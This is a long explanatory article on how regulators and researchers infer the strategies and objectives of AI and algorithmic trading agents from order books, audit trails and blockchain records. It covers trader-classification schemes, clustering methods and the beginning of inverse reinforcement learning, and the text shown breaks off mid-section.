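# Inferring the strategies and objectives of AI trading agents from market data

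## Order books, trading agents and the records regulators hold

An AI trading agent is software that uses a learned model to choose its own trades. Inferring its strategy and objective from market data means working out the rule that produced its orders and the goal that the rule serves. The evidence is the orders the agent placed, changed and cancelled, and the trades that followed. Regulators care about this problem because they police manipulation and normally see a trader's orders well before they see its code, if they ever see the code.

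Researchers have worked on the same problem for human traders and conventional trading programs for well over a decade, and many of the available methods come from that work. But every method is limited by what the records contain, which differs a good deal between markets.

### How an order book works

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book until someone will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available.

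The order book below is an invented example for a real contract, the E-mini S&P 500 future, which tracks the S&P 500 stock index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Globex platform. One contract is worth $50 times the index. Its price moves in steps, or ticks, of 0.25 index points, and each tick is worth $12.50.

| Contracts buyers want | Price | Contracts sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
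| | 1,400.75 | 40 |
| | 1,400.50 | 25 |
| | 1,400.25 | 10 |
| 12 | 1,400.00 | |
| 30 | 1,399.75 | |
| 45 | 1,399.50 | |

The best price a seller can get is 1,400.00 and the best a buyer can get is 1,400.25, one tick apart. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues explain that Globex matches orders with better prices first and, at equal prices, earlier orders first. Orders at each price therefore form a queue.

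Now suppose a trader wants five contracts and leaves this trace, meaning the time-ordered record of one trader's orders, changes, cancellations and fills:

| Time | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | New limit order: buy 5 at 1,399.75 | Waits behind 30 contracts |
| 10:00:04.120 | Change price to 1,400.00 | Waits behind 12 contracts |
| 10:00:06.310 | Fill: 2 at 1,400.00 | 3 contracts still waiting |
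| 10:00:07.000 | Cancel the remaining 3 | Nothing waiting |
| 10:00:07.040 | New market order: buy 3 | Fills at once at 1,400.25 |

The first fill happened when someone else sold 14 contracts at the market price. Twelve went to the buyers ahead in the queue and the last two went to this trader. The trader then cancelled the rest of the order and paid one tick more to get the other three contracts immediately, so the average price for all five was 1,400.15. Real orders can also go through a few other events. Yang and colleagues list stop orders that become active when the price reaches a set level, orders that the exchange's engine removes, and trades that the exchange later reverses.

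Someone watching the public feed would have seen the quantity at 1,400.00 rise from 12 to 17, drop to 3, and disappear. They would not have known that the five added contracts, the cancellation and the purchase at 1,400.25 all came from one trader. Linking these events requires an audit trail, which is a venue's or regulator's full order record and includes the account identifiers that the public feed lacks.

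### Three kinds of automated trader

The oldest kind of trading program follows fixed rules. A programmer writes a rule such as "if the futures contract is cheap relative to the shares in the index, buy the contract and sell the shares", and the program places those orders whenever the condition holds. The rules can run to thousands of lines, but the same inputs generally produce the same orders, and anyone who has the code can in principle work out the strategy by reading it.

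A reinforcement learner gets its strategy from training rather than from rules someone wrote down. Its designers choose a reward function, which gives numerical scores to situations and actions and represents the agent's objective. An example is profit minus a penalty for holding a large position overnight. A training procedure then tries out actions, often in a simulated market, and makes the program more likely to choose those that scored well. The reward function may be a few lines long, but the strategy is spread across the program's learned numbers, where even the designers may struggle to read it.

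A language model only takes in and produces text, so it trades through a harness, the software that supplies its settings, prompts and market data and limits its orders. The harness sends the model a description of the market and the account. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "buy this much of that", which the harness checks and turns into an order. Part of the objective is in the owner's instructions, which are in ordinary language and may be quite vague, and part is in the harness.

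Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two such working systems from their own laboratory. In DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, users put real ETH (the currency of the Ethereum network) into 3,505 accounts called vaults. Every vault used the same model, Qwen3-235B, to trade 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens whose prices depend mostly on popularity. The system called the model for each vault about every five minutes, and the model had to reply with exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Owners steered their vaults with free-text instructions and five sliders, which set trading frequency, risk tolerance, trade size, holding style and diversification. The successor system, DXAP, gives each agent ten tools and lets it set triggers for its next turn.

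A hybrid agent could use a language model to decide to buy and a fixed-rule program to split the purchase into small orders. The program would then set the timing and size of every order that reaches the exchange, and the model's decisions would show only in what the account buys and when it starts buying.

These differences mostly don't matter in law. European rules define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, according to a supervisory briefing reproduced by the regulatory news service RegAlert. The definition covers both a ten-line rule and a language model with a brokerage login, but not software that only routes orders to a venue.

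### Where AI agents trade in late 2026

Barton and colleagues write that by mid-2026 autonomous language-model agents routinely hold and move real money in public markets. Most of what they document is crypto. Users deposited 4,984 ETH in DX Terminal Pro, whose vaults traded roughly $20 million. In the summer of 2026, DXAP had between 91 and 117 agents active at a time on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange for perpetual futures (contracts that track a price and never expire). Most of those agents' accounts traded pretend money at live prices, and their orders never reached a market. The real-money accounts had 5,035 fills, on positions of $14 to $2,000.

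These are one laboratory's figures for its own fleets. They show that thousands of such agents can trade at once with real capital, but they can't be used to estimate AI agents' share of crypto trading. Agents also trade in prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens.

In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported on 20 November that institutional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. These traders are not neutral forecasters, since their own jobs are at stake, but they do know which systems their desks use.

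Mainstream markets do, however, have plenty of automation. Yang and colleagues already described a market dominated by automated trading when they studied E-mini futures. Evidence that a machine placed an order on a futures exchange is therefore very weak evidence that an AI agent placed it.

### Four questions about a trace

An investigator looking at a trace may want to know any of four things:

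1. Was the trader automated?
2. What strategy did it follow, meaning what rule mapped what it saw to the orders it placed?
3. What objective did that strategy serve, such as earning the spread, completing a purchase or moving a price?
4. Was there unlawful intent, the state of mind that a law requires someone to prove?

It is tempting to slide from one to the next. The five-contract trace above is enough to show why that fails.

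The trader cancelled at 10:00:07.000 and sent a new order 40 milliseconds later. People do not read a screen and click that fast, so software handled at least that step, though a person might have pressed one button that both cancelled the old order and sent the new one. The timing does not indicate what kind of software it was or what rule it was following.

Several rules fit the trace. The program might stop waiting after exactly seven seconds, buy at once whenever the queue at its price nearly empties, or treat a sale of 14 contracts as a signal that the price is about to turn. More data can often answer questions about strategy. Here, a longer trace from the same account would help to separate the rules, because they would behave differently on other occasions.

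Suppose the longer trace shows that the agent follows the seven-second rule. Its objective is still unknown. A broker might use this rule to complete a purchase for a pension fund. A market maker, which quotes both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, might use it to buy back contracts it had sold a minute earlier. Or the five contracts could be one half of a bet whose other half is in a different market. A few days of the account's trades in this contract would probably be enough to distinguish the first two objectives, but no amount of E-mini data would identify the third, because the evidence is in the other market.

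Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. This trader did cancel part of an order, but whether that was spoofing legally depends on what the trader planned when placing it. An innocent explanation is much more likely here, since the trader wanted to buy, waited, and then bought. If the account had sold contracts just before the cancellation, suspicion would be reasonable, but the records would still show only conduct, and a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Knowing the trader's objective wouldn't settle the question either, because a trader who only wants to buy cheaply can still use misleading orders to do so.

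### Audit trails in the United States

Yang and colleagues worked from a month of E-mini audit trail data. Their team included a former employee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, and several of its former contractors. Each line of the data has these fields:

- the date, the time the client submitted the order, and the time the matching engine confirmed it, to the millisecond
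- the customer account, and a trader identification number known as tag 50
- an order ID, and a message type (new order, modification, cancellation, trade and so on)
- whether the order is to buy or sell, its price and quantity, and whether it is a market or a limit order

Because Globex follows strict price and time priority, an analyst can replay these messages and rebuild the whole book at any moment. Between about 6,200 and 11,600 accounts traded the contract each day that month, and the team processed billions of messages per trading day. The result is close to ideal for studying behaviour. The analyst knows what the book looked like when each account acted, where its orders stood in the queue, and, by adding up its fills, how its holding in the contract changed through the day. However, no field in the list describes the program that chose the order.

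US stocks and options have their own system, the Consolidated Audit Trail. For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the exchanges had reconstructed trading from separate sources, including "blue sheets", the questionnaires that brokers filled in on request. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record, and they reported it fully implemented in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the system collects the origination of every order, each transfer from one firm or venue to another, and every modification, cancellation and execution. Each firm attaches its own identifiers, and the system links them under one order ID, so a regulator can follow an order from the broker that first received it to the exchange that filled it.

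A second code, the CAT Customer ID, represents the customer. Regulators can use it to link one customer's activity across markets, brokers and accounts, which was very hard with the old sources. This is probably the system's most valuable feature for inference about behaviour, because an analyst who sees only half of a customer's orders can infer the wrong strategy.

The trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, about ten times the yearly volume that the 2016 plan expected. In 2016, the SEC estimated that running it would cost roughly $55.8 million a year. The original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Concerns about cost and privacy led to most of the recent changes.

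In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals. In January 2026 it wrote that exemption into the plan, and allowed the exchanges to delete customer data they already held and to remove the names of companies, foreign individuals and authorised traders. A regulator who wants a name must now get it from the broker, either by a manual request or through the electronic successor to the blue sheets. The loss of names matters little for working out a strategy, because a code groups orders just as well as a name does, but it matters more when someone has to find an agent's owner and ask how the agent works.

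Further amendments in March 2026 aimed to cut costs by shortening how long the Consolidated Audit Trail keeps data and scaling back some of its processing (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information directly to the Commission or its designee, and Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The 29 exchanges and associations that now run it would lose that role, and comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

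So the proposal changes who runs the trail much more than what it contains. Its clock rules do affect inference, however. Firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and clocks that record only manual orders and allocation reports within one second. Even under the 50-millisecond limit, two brokers' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. In the five-contract trace, a single firm's clock stamped both the cancellation and the new purchase, so their order is reliable. If the two messages had gone through different brokers, an analyst relying on the brokers' timestamps could not be sure which came first, or tell a 40-millisecond reaction from a coincidence.

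### Algorithm identifiers in Europe

European rules go further and require the order record to identify the algorithm. The article *Identification of the relevant parties*, which the United Kingdom carried over into its own law, requires trading venues to record five parties for every order: the member that submitted it, the client behind it, any member that routed it for another, the person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or computer algorithm responsible for execution. Because the last two are separate fields, the record should contain two different identifiers in the hybrid case, where a language model makes the investment decision and a fixed-rule program splits up the order.

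In practice, orders carry short codes instead of full identifiers. On Equiduct, a European trading venue, these codes represent the client, the decision-maker and the executing person or algorithm, and members send a mapping that links each code to the full identifier. Similarly, a European Union (2025) regulation requires crypto-asset service providers to record which person or algorithm had primary responsibility for a decision when more than one took part.

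This answers the first of the four questions directly, at least when firms fill in the fields honestly. It also helps with the second, because an analyst can separate the orders of two algorithms that share an account. But the identifier is a label the firm assigns, and it doesn't describe what the algorithm does.

It is also unclear when a trading agent built on a language model needs a new label. The UK version of the transaction-reporting rule, the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires a unique designation for each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm. A fixed-rule program needs a new label when its rules change, because that also changes its code. But the owner of a language-model agent can give it an entirely different strategy by rewriting the prompt, without changing any code. The rule's wording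 leaves open whether the label should then change. If the label depends on the trading strategy, it presumably should, perhaps several times a day. If it depends on the code, one label could cover thousands of agents with different instructions, as in DX Terminal Pro.

A clarification does not look imminent. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considered amending the standards for order records and transaction reports, but in June 2025 it proposed no changes (RegAlert, *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting*, 2025). It preferred a wider review, which ended in July 2026 with ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026). That report recommends merging several overlapping regimes into one framework in which firms report each transaction once. ESMA left the choice of data fields for later, so the future of the algorithm fields is undecided.

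### Blockchain records

Crypto is in some ways the easiest place to study AI agents, because anyone can read the transactions on a public blockchain. An outsider can follow every purchase and sale by a DX Terminal Pro vault without a subpoena or special access.

However, the record identifies traders by address, a string of characters that need not be linked to a name, and one person can create any number of addresses. Many crypto venues also have no order book. The DX Terminal Pro vaults, for example, traded through Uniswap pools, where a trader swaps one token for another against a shared reserve at a price set by a formula. No orders wait in a queue or get cancelled, so investigators lack the evidence from waiting and cancelled orders that they depend on in futures markets.

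### What the records leave out

The most familiar gap in these records is positions held in other markets. A futures audit trail covers futures, while the Consolidated Audit Trail covers stocks and options, so the latter includes a fund that tracks an index but not an E-mini contract on the same index. An account that buys five E-minis may be betting on a rise or offsetting a bet on a fall that it holds elsewhere, and these possibilities lead to opposite conclusions about its objective.

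These records also omit decisions that lead to no order, which are the great majority of decisions for language-model agents. DX Terminal Pro called its model 7.5 million times and produced about 300,000 on-chain actions, or one for every 25 calls. Declining a trade reveals something about an agent's objective, but only the agent's harness logs that decision.

The same goes for prompts, settings and model versions. Of the 91 DXAP agents active on 22 July, 86 used qwen3.7-plus and the rest used other models. To explain a trade, Barton and colleagues had to match it to the prompt template and settings in force at that turn, because the current ones might differ. Their laboratory ran the system and kept the logs, so they could do this. A regulator can demand such logs from a firm it supervises, but the standard order record has no fields for this information. If an owner rewrites an agent's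 instructions at noon, the account may trade differently afterwards, and the record will not show that the instructions changed.

The hardest gap to close is probably the link between accounts and agents. A trading firm may run a dozen programs through one account, which mixes a market maker's quotes with unrelated purchases in the account's records. Trader IDs and European algorithm identifiers help separate the programs if the firm gives each program its own. An owner can also spread a single agent's trades across several brokers or several hundred blockchain addresses. The CAT Customer ID links a customer's accounts in US stocks and options, but it identifies customers, not agents, so an agent that a company sells to a thousand people would appear under a thousand IDs.

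DX Terminal Pro had 3,505 addresses, one model, one harness and thousands of sets of instructions. An investigator trying to explain why many vaults traded alike would do best to treat them as one agent, but would have to treat them as 3,505 separate agents to find out what a particular owner wanted.

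## Sorting traders into types by volume, inventory and timing

Thousands of accounts trade E-mini futures every day, too many to study individually. Analysts usually start by sorting the accounts into types that roughly indicate their strategies, using a few summary numbers such as how much each account traded and what position it held at the close.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, contains the best-known scheme. It uses records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May 2010, with account identifiers, to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six types. Traders in this market have no official roles, such as designated market maker, so the paper based the types on how accounts traded.

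### The six-type scheme

Yang and colleagues applied the scheme to their own month of E-mini data in roughly this form:

| Type | Rule for one day |
|---|---|
| Small trader | Trades 9 contracts or fewer |
| Fundamental buyer | Ends the day with a net purchase above 15% of its volume |
| Fundamental seller | Ends the day with a net sale above 15% of its volume |
| Intermediary | Ends the day with a net position of at most 5% of its volume, and stays close to that position during the day |
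| High-frequency trader | An intermediary in the top 7% by volume |
| Opportunistic trader | Any other account |

The net position is contracts bought minus contracts sold, starting from zero each morning. Opportunistic traders include accounts whose net position ends the day between 5% and 15%, and accounts that end nearly flat after larger swings.

Suppose a program buys ten contracts whenever the price falls by one index point and sells ten whenever it rises by one point. On Monday the index future falls 20 points, through 60 one-point drops and 40 one-point rises. The program buys 600 contracts and sells 400, so its volume is 1,000 and its net position is 200, or 20% of volume, which makes it a fundamental buyer.

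On Tuesday the market falls by only 12 points, in 56 steps down and 44 up. The program buys 560 and sells 440, so its net position is 12% of its volume and it now counts as an opportunistic trader, although its code is unchanged. If the market rose 20 points on Wednesday, the same program would count as a fundamental seller.

A day with a net fall of four points would bring the program's closing position down to 4%, low enough for an intermediary, but the program would also have to pass a test of its position during the day. In the final version of their rules, Kirilenko and colleagues measure how far the position at the end of each minute is from the closing position and take the root mean square of those distances. This figure must average no more than 0.5% of daily volume over three days. For an account trading 1,000 contracts a day, that is a typical distance of five contracts, so our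 program would fail because it trades ten at a time.

An account trading 100,000 contracts a day can typically be up to 500 contracts from its closing position, a limit that is much easier to meet than it sounds. An account that tossed a coin before each of 100,000 one-contract trades to decide whether to buy or sell would typically close with a position of around 300 contracts, or 0.3% of its volume. Its distance from that position during the day would average a little over 0.2% of volume. It would usually pass both tests, and with that volume it might well count as a high-frequency trader. With only 1,000 coin tosses, the average distance would be about 2% of volume and the account would fail. An account can therefore have a low position relative to its volume because it trades a great deal without a preferred direction, even if it makes no attempt to control risk.

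Kirilenko and colleagues found separately that the combined position of the real high-frequency traders tended to return towards zero, so these traders were not buying and selling at random. But the sorting rule doesn't test for this tendency.

Their final rules also differ from the table by averaging the intermediary tests over three days and by classifying the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the three days before the crash, an average of 15 active high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of volume, and 189 market makers for another 10%. More than 6,000 small traders accounted for less than 1%.

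The name "market maker" can mislead here. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on completed trades but not on unfilled orders, so they could not check whether these accounts quoted on both sides of the book. They could, however, see which order in each trade had been waiting in the book. High-frequency traders took waiting orders for about half of the contracts they traded, and market makers did so for 35%. A trader who only wants to earn the spread would normally wait for others to take its orders, so at least some of this trading probably had another purpose.

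### The four-week re-test

Yang and colleagues first tested positions during the day against a fluctuation limit of 1.5% of the closing level, but found that the rule did not define how to measure fluctuation. After consulting Kirilenko and colleagues, they chose the standard deviation of the account's net position, measured at each market event rather than each second.

With that measure, the 1.5% limit put almost all of the largest accounts among the opportunistic traders, even though their end-of-day positions were low for that group. Yang and colleagues therefore loosened the limit, so that the standard deviation only had to be smaller than the closing position itself. Most of the high-volume accounts then fell into the high-frequency group, which matched the registration information the team could obtain.

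This was a sensible fix, and checking it against registrations was better than relying on the numbers alone. But read literally, the new rule excludes any account that ends the day exactly flat, because no standard deviation is smaller than zero. Ending flat is supposed to be a mark of high-frequency trading. The counts are also hard to reproduce. The scheme found an average of 38 high-frequency traders a day, and the daily figures show about 180 other intermediaries, so high-frequency traders made up about 17% of the combined group rather than 7%.

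The more serious problem was that accounts often changed type. Of about 120 high-volume accounts that traded consistently over the four weeks, only 36% kept one type throughout. Among the ten largest, only four did. The others switched between high-frequency trader, intermediary and opportunistic trader, the three types that matter most for studying automated trading.

Some of these accounts may have changed strategy, while others, like the program above, may have crossed a threshold because the market moved differently. The types don't show which explanation is right, and Yang and colleagues give examples of both. They suggest that a high-frequency trader may briefly act like an opportunistic one, and they attribute the misclassification of particular accounts to the fixed ratio.

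Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoffs are specific to their sample and that an account can be a fundamental buyer one day and a small trader the next. This did little harm to their comparison of groups over four days. A regulator following one agent for months would do better to track the underlying ratios, so that a move from 14.9% to 15.1% appears as a small change rather than a switch from one type to another.

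### Clustering accounts by behaviour

Clustering groups accounts that resemble each other, without requiring someone to define the types first. Mankad, Michailidis and Kirilenko (2013), in *Discovering the ecosystem of an electronic financial market*, designed a version that also takes account of time. It works as follows:

1. Divide the month into periods of 600 transactions. For each account and period, calculate the volume, trades per second, change in position, position since the morning, and median time between trades.
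2. Subtract the average of each measure across all accounts, so that a busy market doesn't make everyone look unusual.
3. Search for a group of accounts that differ from the average in a similar way on some of the measures. Add or drop accounts and measures until the fit stops improving.
4. Shuffle the data and search again. Keep the group only if it is stronger than the groups that turn up in three shuffled versions.
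5. Subtract the group's pattern from the data and look for another group, until none passes.

The method also penalises changes in a group's pattern from one period to the next, which filters out brief shifts in behaviour. In a small test with two planted groups, this smoothing raised the detection rate from 41% to 88% for the group whose behaviour varied over time, with almost no change in false positives.

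Applying the method to 6,387 simulated E-mini accounts produced five types much like those of Kirilenko and colleagues, including seven high-frequency traders and 73 market makers. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the simulated traders were built on the original six types, so the method partly recovered what the designers had put in. Mankad and colleagues report broadly similar results from real regulatory data, which they had used first, but the CFTC suspended academic use of such data after a complaint from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

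Kirilenko and colleagues describe the method as free of user-specified cutoffs, but in the published article they apply cutoffs to the smoothed values to separate the five types. Clustering cleaned the data, but people still set the boundaries between types, such as the one between market makers and opportunistic traders.

### Testing the sorters on known traders

Real market data rarely shows which strategy each trader follows. In *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*, Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by simulating a market with 1,590 traders whose rules they wrote themselves. The traders belonged to 15 types in five families: market makers, traders splitting up large orders, chartists who trade on past prices, fundamentalists who know a hidden true value, and noise traders who act at random.

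A support vector machine, a standard classifier, was trained on labelled examples of each type and tested on other traders. With 18 measures of behaviour, it classified 99% of them correctly. With the nine measures common in earlier research, such as order size, cancellation ratio and time between orders, it classified 85% correctly. Two thirds of the test cases were noise traders, so labelling every trader a noise trader would have scored 67%.

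The average doesn't show how much the results differed by trader type. The classifier identified every market maker with either set of measures, but it identified no fundamentalists with the nine usual ones.

The simulation's formulas explain why. Leaving out random noise, the two kinds of trader predict the next price change like this:

- Chartist: weight × (current price − past price)
- Fundamentalist: weight × (hidden value − current price)

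Both then place and cancel orders by the same procedure. They differ only in the information they base the prediction on, and the nine measures contain no price information. The extra measures relate each order to recent price changes and to profits around jumps in the hidden value. With these, the classifier can identify 31% to 82% of the fundamentalists, depending on the subtype. For a real company, an analyst could use the times of major announcements in place of the jumps.

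Wilinski and colleagues also combined the orders of each non-noise trader with those of two noise traders, which resembles a firm running several programs through one account. This left no separate noise traders to identify. Compared with an unmixed test that also excluded them, mixing lowered accuracy from about 59% to 58% with nine measures, and from about 97% to 91% with all 18. The 85% accuracy with nine measures isn't a fair baseline because that test included noise traders. At least in this simulation, the choice of measures affected accuracy more than mixing did.

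These results come from a classifier trained on correct labels, which regulators seldom have. Clustering without labels was always significantly less accurate, and Wilinski and colleagues warn that it can be misleading. The traders in their study follow fixed rules, so an agent that learns would probably be harder to classify.

### Clustering orders and algorithms

An analyst without account identifiers can still cluster individual orders. Zhang, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ClusterLOB* with a year of Nasdaq messages for 15 stocks. They described each order by six features and sorted each day's orders into three groups using K-means++, an algorithm that divides data into a number of groups chosen in advance. They interpreted the groups as directional, opportunistic and market-making traders.

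In a validation test, trading signals built from the groups performed better than signals built without clustering. This is good evidence that the groups contain information about prices. The test doesn't show whether the groups are named correctly, because the traders' true identities were unavailable and one trader's orders could end up in all three groups.

European algorithm identifiers allow a more direct approach. In *Statistical Predictions of Trading Strategies in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used 16 weeks of messages for four shares on Euronext Amsterdam, with codes identifying the algorithm and exchange member behind them. They built models to predict the direction, price and volume of orders from information such as the state of the order book and the algorithm's own holdings. They then clustered the models' coefficients, so the groups reflect how traders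 respond to conditions, which is closer to a strategy than total volume is.

The algorithms that firms had registered as liquidity providers varied more in their behaviour than those in any other trading capacity. Firms can register algorithms for the same purpose and still give them very different rules, so official labels can mislead just as statistical ones can.

### Accounts that trade in step

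A different approach looks for accounts that act together. Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, studied trading in Nokia shares from 1998 to 2003. Their method needs only each investor's daily purchases and sales, so it could also work on a blockchain exchange with no order book.

For each investor and day, they divided purchases minus sales by purchases plus sales. A ratio above 0.01 meant the investor was buying, a ratio below −0.01 meant selling, and anything in between meant doing both in nearly equal amounts. For every pair of investors, they then counted the days on which particular states coincided and calculated how likely so many matches would be by chance.

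Suppose two investors are both active for 1,000 days and each buys on 50 of them. If they choose their days independently, they should both buy on about 2.5 days, and 20 shared days would be extremely unlikely. Tumminello and colleagues compared 11,385 investors in nine combinations of states, which required about 583 million tests. To keep chance matches out of so many tests, they linked two investors only if the probability of that much overlap by chance was below about 1 in 58 billion.

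Even so, 36,664 links between 3,118 investors remained. In 55% of the links, the two investors both bought together and sold together. A network algorithm divided the investors into 356 clusters, the largest with 527 members. Tumminello and colleagues thought some clusters were probably market makers and day traders, because their members bought and sold similar amounts within the day. They deliberately did not try to infer the strategies behind the clusters.

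Co-trading networks could be useful for studying AI agents, because many accounts may run on one model. Such a network might point to several hundred addresses that depend on the same agent even if nothing else connects them, but it would not show why they trade together. They could share a model or an owner, or they could be separate programs reacting to the same news. An analyst would want to compare their behaviour on days without major news before deciding.

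Grouping accounts also changes the apparent number of traders of each type. *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (2026) first sorted 2,136 trading desks by criteria such as the share of market orders and how long orders waited before cancellation. This gave 532 high-frequency desks, while about half of all desks fell into "others". The study then clustered the server IDs that sent the orders, using their daily activity across order types and 4,164 securities, and found 186 participants, 68 of them high-frequency traders. Treating every desk as a separate trader would therefore have overstated the number of high-frequency traders almost eightfold.

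### How regulators define high-frequency trading

Regulators usually define high-frequency trading by technology and speed as well as by trading patterns. The SEC's 2010 description, as Yang and colleagues report it, has five marks:

- extremely fast and sophisticated programs
- computers placed next to the exchange's own, and direct data feeds
- positions that last for very short periods
- many orders that the trader cancels soon after submission
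- a nearly flat position at the end of the day

An audit trail can show the last three fairly directly, but a regulator may need information from the firm or the exchange to establish the first two. The six-type scheme uses only the flat position and the volume, so the two approaches won't always identify the same firms.

The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, classify algorithmic trading as high-frequency if it uses fast infrastructure, involves no human intervention in individual orders, and has a high message rate. A high rate means an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue.

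In a 2014 study of European shares, ESMA compared two ways of identifying high-frequency traders. One classified firms by whether high-frequency trading was their main business, and the other by how quickly they changed or cancelled their orders. The first method attributed 24% of the value traded to high-frequency traders, and the second 43%. Much of the gap comes from investment banks, which may run very fast trading desks even though high-frequency trading is not their main business.

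AI agents can easily fall outside all of these definitions. The vaults in DX Terminal Pro averaged only about four on-chain actions a day. An agent that traded single E-mini contracts at that pace would count as a small trader under the six-type scheme, whatever its owner had told it to do, and a search for AI agents among high-frequency traders would miss it.

### What a type says about an objective

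An account's type can rule out some objectives. An account that ends every day nearly flat is not building a long-term position in that contract, and an account whose net purchases are 40% of its volume for the day is not just earning the spread that day. Types therefore help in choosing which of several thousand accounts to examine first.

However, each label can cover traders with different strategies and objectives. A fundamental buyer may be investing, hedging a position elsewhere, or buying for a client. The program in the example got this label without any view about the value of the index. On 6 May 2010, the largest seller of E-minis was a mutual fund group hedging shares it already owned, which investigators could not have learned from the label "fundamental seller". High-frequency traders may be making markets, trading on price differences between related assets, or betting on news.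 "Opportunistic trader" is even less informative because it covers everyone the other rules don't classify.

The six types also don't help much in identifying unlawful intent. They depend on completed trades, while the main evidence of spoofing is in cancelled orders. Two accounts with identical purchases and sales would receive the same type even if one had also placed thousands of misleading orders. Yang and colleagues tried to infer objectives more directly by estimating a reward function for each account from its orders, including cancelled ones.

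## Estimating a trader's objective with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. If it worked perfectly, a regulator could use it to turn an account's orders and cancellations into a numerical description of what the trader was trying to achieve.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on the assumption that the trader's observed behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, for some unknown reward. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption and applies the method to payment fraud.

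### From behaviour back to reward

An analyst first needs a simplified model of the trader's situation, known as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- states, which are the situations the trader can be in
- actions, which are the things it can do
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state
- a reward function, which scores states or actions
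- a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one

In the inverse problem, the analyst has or can estimate everything except the reward function.

Suppose a trader can hold either one contract or none, and can switch or stay put in each period. The records show that it buys whenever it holds nothing and never sells. Suppose also that its reward is 1 for each period it starts with a contract and 0 for each period it starts without one. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Starting with nothing and buying earns 0 now and 10 one period later, which is worth 9 today. Buying is better than staying out because it leads to a state worth 10 instead of 9, and keeping the contract is better than selling it for the same reason, so the reward fits the behaviour.

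Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the general form of this check in 2000. A reward fits the observed strategy only if, for every alternative action a:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor. Pπ is the table of transition probabilities under the observed strategy, Pa is the table if the trader takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹ r gives the value of every state, like the 10 and the 9 above. The inequality therefore requires that in every state the observed action leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would.

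In the two-state example, this means only that the reward for holding must be at least as large as the reward for not holding. Rewards of 1 and 0 meet this requirement, but so do 1,000 and 0, or 7 and 7.

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. Yang and colleagues point out this trivial solution. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) find the same problem in games with several players, where payoffs of zero for everyone fit whatever the players do. An analyst therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and the estimated objective can depend heavily on that rule.

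### Building the model from E-mini orders

After rebuilding the order book from the audit trail, Yang and colleagues described each moment with five numbers. Four measure the imbalance between the volume buyers want and the volume sellers offer at the best, second-best, third-best and fifth-best prices. The last is the account's inventory, meaning the position it holds. They coded each number as low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. Neutral means within 1.96 standard deviations of the average.

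This is a coarse description of a market. If the five numbers were independent and followed bell curves, all five would be neutral about 77% of the time. One state would then cover most of the trading day, and an account would rarely or never visit many of the others.

The states also leave out the time, the recent price trend and any target quantity. A reward function over them can represent a preference for buying when buy orders outweigh sell orders, but no amount of data would let it represent a goal such as "buy 5,000 contracts by noon" or "offset the shares we bought this morning".

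Yang and colleagues defined the actions by dividing the book into ten price zones, five on each side. A trader can place a limit order in any zone, cancel one in any zone, or send a market order to buy or sell, which makes 22 actions. (The paper later counts 30 actions per state without explaining the difference.) An order for several contracts counts as repeated one-contract actions. Unlike the six trader types, this model includes cancellations, so an account that keeps placing and cancelling orders will have a distinctive pattern of actions even if none of those orders trades.

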